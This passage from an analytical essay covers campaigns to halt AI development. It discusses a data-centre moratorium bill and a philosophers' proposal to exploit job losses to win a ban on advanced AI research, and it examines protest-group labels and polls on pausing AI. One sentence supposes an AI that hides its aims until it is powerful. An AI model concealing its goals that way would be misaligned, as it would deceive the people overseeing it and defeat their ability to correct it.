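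The condition for ending the halt is clear but weak. The halt ends when a study and its findings are complete, so building could resume even if the state had described the problems well but solved none of them.

The case for the federal moratorium is weaker. Mass unemployment and extinction would be grave, and Sanders could argue that companies have little reason to accept reform while they can keep building. A moratorium would put pressure on them, much as a strike does. But many of the harms Ocasio-Cortez listed would continue, because existing data centres have more than enough computing power for deepfakes and surveillance. Congress could also address utility bills, subsidies and local consent through ordinary permit rules.

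The bill is weakest on the fourth condition, because meeting one complaint wouldn't shorten the halt. If data centres paid all their own costs, people who had wanted the moratorium only because of their household bills would still be subject to it until the other seven conditions were met. A separate bill for each complaint would avoid this. Sanders has since introduced a bill aimed at superintelligence, which makes it easier to judge the data-centre bill as a response to present harms.

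### Using unemployment to win a ban

Conversely, people who already want a halt because they fear extinction can use a present harm to get it. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose this in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, arguing that anger over lost jobs may be the best way to win a lasting ban on advanced AI research.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested that, because safety work prevents small accidents that might frighten people into banning dangerous research, it might be better to let some happen and then exploit them. In reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible. They also doubt that it would work, because companies can dismiss a minor accident as a fault they can fix, a major one may come too late, and an AI that hides its aims until it is powerful might cause no accidents beforehand.

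Unemployment is harder to dismiss. If AI replaced workers quickly, many would be out of work while they looked for another job or retrained, and some wouldn't retrain because they would expect AI to take the next job too. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions in many countries to demand a freeze on AI research, perhaps with support from small businesses. The freeze would protect jobs and, "incidentally", prevent extinction. They cite the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, to show how angry displaced workers can become. But Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the Luddites failed to stop the machines from spreading.

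The strategy depends on the job losses being sudden, because workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves or accept small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who fear extinction might support faster automation and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income.

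They admit that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious". In defence, they argue that we usually let employers replace workers with machines, in large part because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. But an employer who installs a machine wants cheaper goods, and would be just as pleased if the dismissed workers found better jobs the next day. The strategy would fail if they did, because it depends on their suffering. The appeal to long-run benefits is also weaker here, because the strategy aims to stop the technology that would bring many of them.

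It would also be dishonest. Sterri and Skjelbred describe a division of labour in which some people speed up automation while others build alliances with the workers it harms. They acknowledge that making the plan public might undermine it. Kant held that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret, and this plan seems to be a clear example. Sterri and Skjelbred published it openly in a journal, but the union members they hope to mobilise would still be right to feel used.

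People who fear extinction from AI could be honest with unions about that fear, support income for workers who lose their jobs, and ask for help with a ban that both groups want for their own reasons. This would probably produce less anger, and it might not produce a ban. But the unions would know what they were agreeing to, and nobody would have to make unemployment worse.

Sterri and Skjelbred also discuss dangers to the rest of society. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, desperate voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might make war more likely and a global ban harder to negotiate. They also address the worry that AI might become dangerous before it takes many jobs, and argue that investors want to see profitable products before they pay for stronger models. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but investors have also put a lot of money into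 AI hoping for profits that are still years away.

Even if the strategy succeeded, the ban might not last. Workers who fear for their wages object to AI only while it threatens their income, so a government could answer them with generous payments or reserved jobs. That would satisfy most of the movement without making AI any safer. A ban that kept AI out of offices and factories would also weaken its own support, because people would have work again and, after twenty years, many voters would not remember the crisis.

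The two groups also need different bans. A ban on using AI for translation would protect a translator's job even if companies kept building more powerful systems, but someone who fears extinction needs companies to stop building them. When Sterri and Skjelbred consider slowing automation instead, they warn that a ban on deployment would probably not prevent research into dangerous systems. Unions could well settle for such a ban, however, and governments would find it easier to grant because their armed forces could keep developing AI.

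If unions led a ban, they might also end safety research for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would allow such research, so that the ban could one day end safely. That may be too much to expect of people who joined the campaign to keep their jobs, because proof that AI was safe would give them reason to worry that employers would soon use it.

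## How positions are misread in labels, coalitions and polls

If unions and people who fear extinction from AI marched together for a ban on AI research, most newspapers would probably call all of them anti-AI. But one marcher might be a translator who only wants to keep her job, while another might use AI every day and worry only about superintelligence.

### The "anti-AI" label

On 28 November 2025, Transformer updated its guide to the protest groups to clarify that they do not all oppose all forms of AI. In comments below the article, supporters of PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI". One asked for a new title, and another wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", which was "COMPLETELY different". The title now mentions only "groups protesting over AI", so the commenters may have been objecting to an earlier title.

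Supporters of a pause have a good case for calling themselves "anti-AGI" rather than "anti-AI". PauseAI exempts narrow AI, and its FAQ says that most of its people consider themselves techno-optimists and that many work in AI development. But "anti-AGI" makes the pause sound more permanent and narrower than it is. PauseAI would lift the halt if a condition were met, and its limits would also cover new models that few people would call AGI.

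For Stop AI, with its very low compute cap, "anti-AI" is closer to the truth.

Readers can test a claim based on a label like "anti-AI" by replacing the label with what the group wants to stop and when it would allow that work to resume. PauseAI, for example, wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems, so calling it "anti-AI" doesn't show that it opposes software that finds tumours.

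Labels for researchers cause similar trouble, as *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) points out. Calling bias "near-term" makes the people who study it sound short-sighted, though bias will be around for a long time. Calling loss of control "long-term" may be wrong if it happens within ten years. "Ethics" is a poor name for one side, because some of the best-known moral philosophers who work on AI are longtermists. And if "safety" refers only to extinction, it leaves out harms such as wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition.

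### Two camps that don't hold together

The same paper was an early argument that the two concerns are compatible. It describes two caricatures, called Ethics and Alignment. People in the Ethics caricature worry about inequality, prejudice and the mistreatment of workers, and think companies exaggerate what AI can do. People in the Alignment caricature worry about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, and believe the claims about AI's power.

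The paper finds one large disagreement behind the caricatures, over how likely AI is to escape human control. The Alignment side generally expects somebody will eventually build systems that nobody can control, while the Ethics side considers the risk negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. Many of their other quarrels follow from this, including how urgent the problem is, who should get research money, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

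But both sides think that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and both partly blame competition and weak accountability. Many people also fit neither caricature. For example, someone might expect AI to take over most paid work soon and still think the idea that it could cause human extinction is a fantasy.

The paper argues persuasively that the two sides' concerns are compatible, since a person can worry about both biased software and extinction, and the Zurich experiments on news headlines suggest that readers can do so. That doesn't make their demands compatible. Someone who thinks loss of control is practically impossible has no reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt meant to prevent it. Parts of the paper are also hard to check, because it omits some references to protect individuals and gives no figures for its claim that only a minority reject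 attempts to bring the two sides together.

The philosopher Émile Torres fits neither camp. Torres is a prominent critic of the AI safety movement and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and supplies much of AI safety's funding. Torres has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". People who sort critics into two camps would expect Torres to reject a halt to AI development, as many critics of current AI practice do.

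Yet Transformer counts Torres among the most prominent supporters of Stop AI, which makes the most drastic demands of any of these groups. Torres appeared on the first episode of its podcast and posted a photograph in a "Stop AI" T-shirt. Torres has also warned that people in the AI safety community might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings to prevent AGI, and mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing for this.

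A person can consistently distrust a movement, reject its philosophy, and still want to stop the same machines. But a T-shirt doesn't show which of Stop AI's demands its wearer accepts, so we can't infer from it that Torres wants to destroy every model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Campaigners for a halt also quarrel with people who broadly agree with them. Stop AI has criticised Yudkowsky on social media, and a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, though both men have called for halts. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published plan to criticising Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work. Hostility to "AI safety" therefore does not reliably show whether someone wants a halt.

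### One statement, many reasons

The organisers of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence kept it short so that many kinds of people could sign it. Some signatories added personal notes, which Hardin published. Each answer in the last column of the table is inferred from a sentence or two, so some may be wrong.

| Signatory | What the note objects to | Would proof of safety and control be enough? |
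|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI that could harm people through faulty aims or malicious use | Not entirely; he also wants the public to have more say |
| Stuart Russell | A significant chance of human extinction, by the developers' own account | Probably |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements | No |
| Prince Harry | AI that replaces humanity instead of serving it | Unclear |
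| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Machines that nobody can control, which he also calls immoral and unnecessary | Perhaps not |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | A threat to "the very foundations of our common humanity" | Probably not |

Gordon-Levitt's note criticizes how AI is being done, but it is attached to a call for a halt. He complains about products already on sale and says these are what big technology companies mean by building superintelligence, whereas the statement concerns a far more capable kind of AI. Fortune (2025) mentions his recent concerns about Meta's AI products. Reforming those products would answer much of his complaint without bringing anyone closer to controlling a superintelligence. Even if scientists learned to control one, he could still object to a company using it to advertise to children.

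Prince Harry writes that the test of progress is "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer". Someone could say this in support of a ban, a slowdown or better regulation. He adds that there is no second chance, which suggests that he fears something irreversible. But he doesn't mention extinction, so a headline saying he fears AI will kill everyone would go beyond what he wrote.

A signature is evidence that someone accepts the text, and usually of nothing more. Interviews with signatories of the 2023 letter also suggested this. Hundreds of people may sign the same text for different reasons, so a signatory's own words are better evidence of why they signed. News summaries also need checking. Fortune described the statement as a call for a ban until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, but left out the condition of public support.

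People often support one law for different reasons, so it would be just as wrong to call the coalition dishonest because its members disagree. The disagreement will matter if the conditions for lifting the prohibition are ever close to being met, because Russell might then be ready to go ahead while Robinson and Gordon-Levitt might not.

### The accusation of a hidden aim

Some opponents of a pause say nearly everyone who asks for one really wants a permanent stop and says "pause" because the truth would put voters off. A few people who openly want a stop make the same accusation.

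Many supporters of a pause expect it to last a long time, but that doesn't show they are hiding their real aim. Suppose one woman expects researchers to find a way to control superintelligence within five years, while her neighbour thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance they ever will. Both can sincerely ask for a pause until researchers succeed. The neighbour is hiding her aim only if she would still want the pause after that.

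Private messages in which a group's leaders said they wanted a permanent ban would be strong evidence for the accusation. It would also count against a group if it added new conditions after developers had met the old ones, or opposed research that could help meet them. It would be hard to accuse a group that published a specific test, supported work towards passing it and agreed to accept an outside body's verdict, or one that accepted a date on which the halt would end unless legislators renewed it.

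By these standards, the public evidence that PauseAI secretly wants a permanent pause is weak. It openly accepts that its pause might never end. In April 2026 it added a veto over even safe systems, which makes the pause harder to end but doesn't show that PauseAI never wants it to end. PauseAI had already asked for democratic control as well as safety, and nobody had met either condition.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are a difficult case for the accusers because they publicly reject a permanent ban, despite being about as pessimistic as anyone in this debate. The best evidence for the accusation is probably a published proposal by two philosophers, Sterri and Skjelbred, to use anger over lost jobs to win a lasting ban. Some people who fear extinction have therefore considered using a more popular complaint to get what they want, but the proposal doesn't show what PauseAI's leaders think in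 private.

Even if the accusation were true of some campaigners, it would not refute their arguments, because their motives don't affect how dangerous superintelligence is. It would be a reason to specify in the law what would end the halt and who decides, so that the halt ends on those terms whatever its first supporters hoped for.

### Polls that measure discontent

In an AP-NORC Center poll in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A year earlier, in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable, or ever, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. The AP-NORC question was about speed, not a halt, though a campaigner could quote any of the three figures as support for one.

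A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want companies to stop, slow down, or wait for Congress to write rules. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, so his "too fast" could express a fear of losing his job, a fear of machines, or both.

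Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February, before a summer of alarming incidents. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent chose that answer, close to the 64 per cent who said "too fast" to AP-NORC. But 16 per cent of Pew's participants said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers about pace add up to 99 per cent. Among people who gave an opinion about the pace, 75 per cent said "too quickly" to Pew (63 ÷ 84) and 65 per cent said "too fast" to AP-NORC (64 ÷ 99). We can't tell from these two polls whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same.

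The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent of respondents to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll thought AI was bad for society, though 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. About two thirds opposed building new data centres. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, 65 per cent saw a high risk to jobs, and 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. These dislikes and fears don't show what people would ban, since someone can see a high risk and still prefer safety rules to a halt.

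### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The 2025 poll is the natural one for halt campaigners to quote, because the institute released it with the statement on superintelligence. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm first described superhuman AI to respondents as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

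The 64 per cent of adults who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions included two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of adults thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. In the press release, Hardin described all of them as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, which misstates the views of the nearly half who wanted a permanent ban.

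*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) puts support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" at 5 per cent, but that figure counts only people who said companies should develop the technology as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette found that 16 per cent supported developing superhuman AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. About 11 per cent had therefore chosen normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but his figure includes that 11 per cent and everyone who was undecided.

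Finally, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. This is support for reform, because companies would still be developing AI. Since 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, and the two figures add up to 137, at least 37 per cent of participants must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards, which is roughly what PauseAI wants, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded cautious.

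Some participants do seem to have agreed rather easily. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development. Some must therefore have supported both, which is harder to explain as wanting one first and the other later. Large majorities of adults also thought that curing diseases and spreading education were good reasons to develop expert-level AI. The poll is good evidence that Americans are wary of superhuman AI, but weaker evidence that they would choose a halt if they had to give something up for it.

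### What else was on offer

The AI Policy Institute tested this by making people choose between options. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, recruited through online panels. One option, though called a ban, was a pause on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The institute is a policy group, not a neutral pollster, but it published the full wording of its questions.

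The ban was chosen by 63 per cent of respondents when the only alternative was no regulation, which 17 per cent chose. Only 21 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66 per cent chose. A campaigner could report 63 per cent support for a halt and an opponent could report 21 per cent, both from the same survey. The institute reasonably interprets the 63 per cent as a rejection of having no rules.

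But the lower figure may understate support for stopping. The standards would require safeguards to prevent AI from evading human control. If nobody knows how to build such safeguards for a very powerful system, a strict regulator would have to forbid that system until somebody did. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. At least 48 per cent of voters (82 + 66 − 100) must therefore have agreed with this while preferring standards to a ban, and so endorsed a halt, perhaps without realising it.

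The institute's questions about local data centres come close to the reform test. Given a choice between data centres without AI-specific rules and none at all, 57 per cent wanted none. When the data centres came with safeguards, that fell by a third, to 38 per cent. Those who still wanted none may distrust the safeguards or object in principle. They may also have a practical complaint, since the safeguards covered security, transparency, extreme risks and retraining for workers, but not water or electricity bills.

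Polls even differ on which age group dislikes AI most. In this survey, 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. In the poll for ABC News, young people were the most likely to say that AI was bad for society. Differences between the samples may explain part of this, but the questions also differed, and being concerned about AI isn't the same as judging it bad.

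### A pause, a slowdown or a ban

Two polls from the same week of September 2026 seem to disagree about halting AI development. The polling firm Public First, working for Politico, asked people in six countries whether developers should pause to reduce the risks because AI was already good enough, or continue in order to gain significant benefits. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that, depending on the country, 45.1 to 50.8 per cent chose the pause and 30.6 to 39.8 per cent chose to continue. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

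Both results can be true, because people who wanted slower development had to choose between a pause and continuation in the Politico poll, and many probably chose the pause. "Stop" also sounds more permanent than "pause". We can't tell from either result how people would feel about stopping only superintelligence.

Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but in its own figures support ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. With a margin of error of 2.2 points, no country had a clear majority, though more people chose a pause than continuation in all six countries.

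Bryson Gillette polled on superintelligence again at the end of that month. *US Voters Are Opposed to Superintelligent AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of registered voters opposed companies building it. This doesn't show that opposition fell from the previous year's 64 per cent, because the earlier poll covered all adults and offered them the option of waiting until the technology was safe. A respondent might also oppose companies building superintelligence but trust a public laboratory to do it.

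Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports the highest figure for a specific bill. The bill combines a pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new government department, so a voter who liked only the department might have said yes. The article appeared on 10 September, before the sponsors introduced the narrower version of the bill, so the voters can't have been judging the final text.

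The table sorts the main questions by what their answers can show.

| Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? (September 2026) | 64% yes | Discontent |
| Is AI bad for society? (October 2026) | 57% yes | Discontent |
| Should development be slow and heavily regulated? (2025) | 73% support | Support for reform |
| Should anyone develop superhuman AI? (2025) | 30% never; 34% only once it is safe | Support for a permanent ban and for a pause |
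| Ban on stronger systems until they are safe, or mandatory standards? (June 2026) | 21% ban | Support for a halt over reform |
| The same ban, or no regulation? (June 2026) | 63% ban | Either a wish for a halt or discontent with having no rules |
| Pause AI, or continue for its benefits? (September 2026) | 45–51% pause | Either a wish for a halt or a wish to slow down |
| Should companies build superintelligent AI? (September 2026) | 58% opposed | Either an objection to the technology or distrust of the companies |

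A pollster could separate these views by asking everyone who wants a halt up to two more questions. The first is whether they would still want it if companies paid for their training data, treated their workers well and covered the full cost of their electricity. People who changed their minds would be practice critics. The pollster could then ask the rest whether they would lift the halt if independent scientists agreed that people could control the new systems. Those who said yes would support a pause, and those who said no would want a permanent ban or doubt that such an agreement could be trusted. The pollster would also need to specify which systems the questions cover, because "AI" could mean a superintelligence or an email filter.
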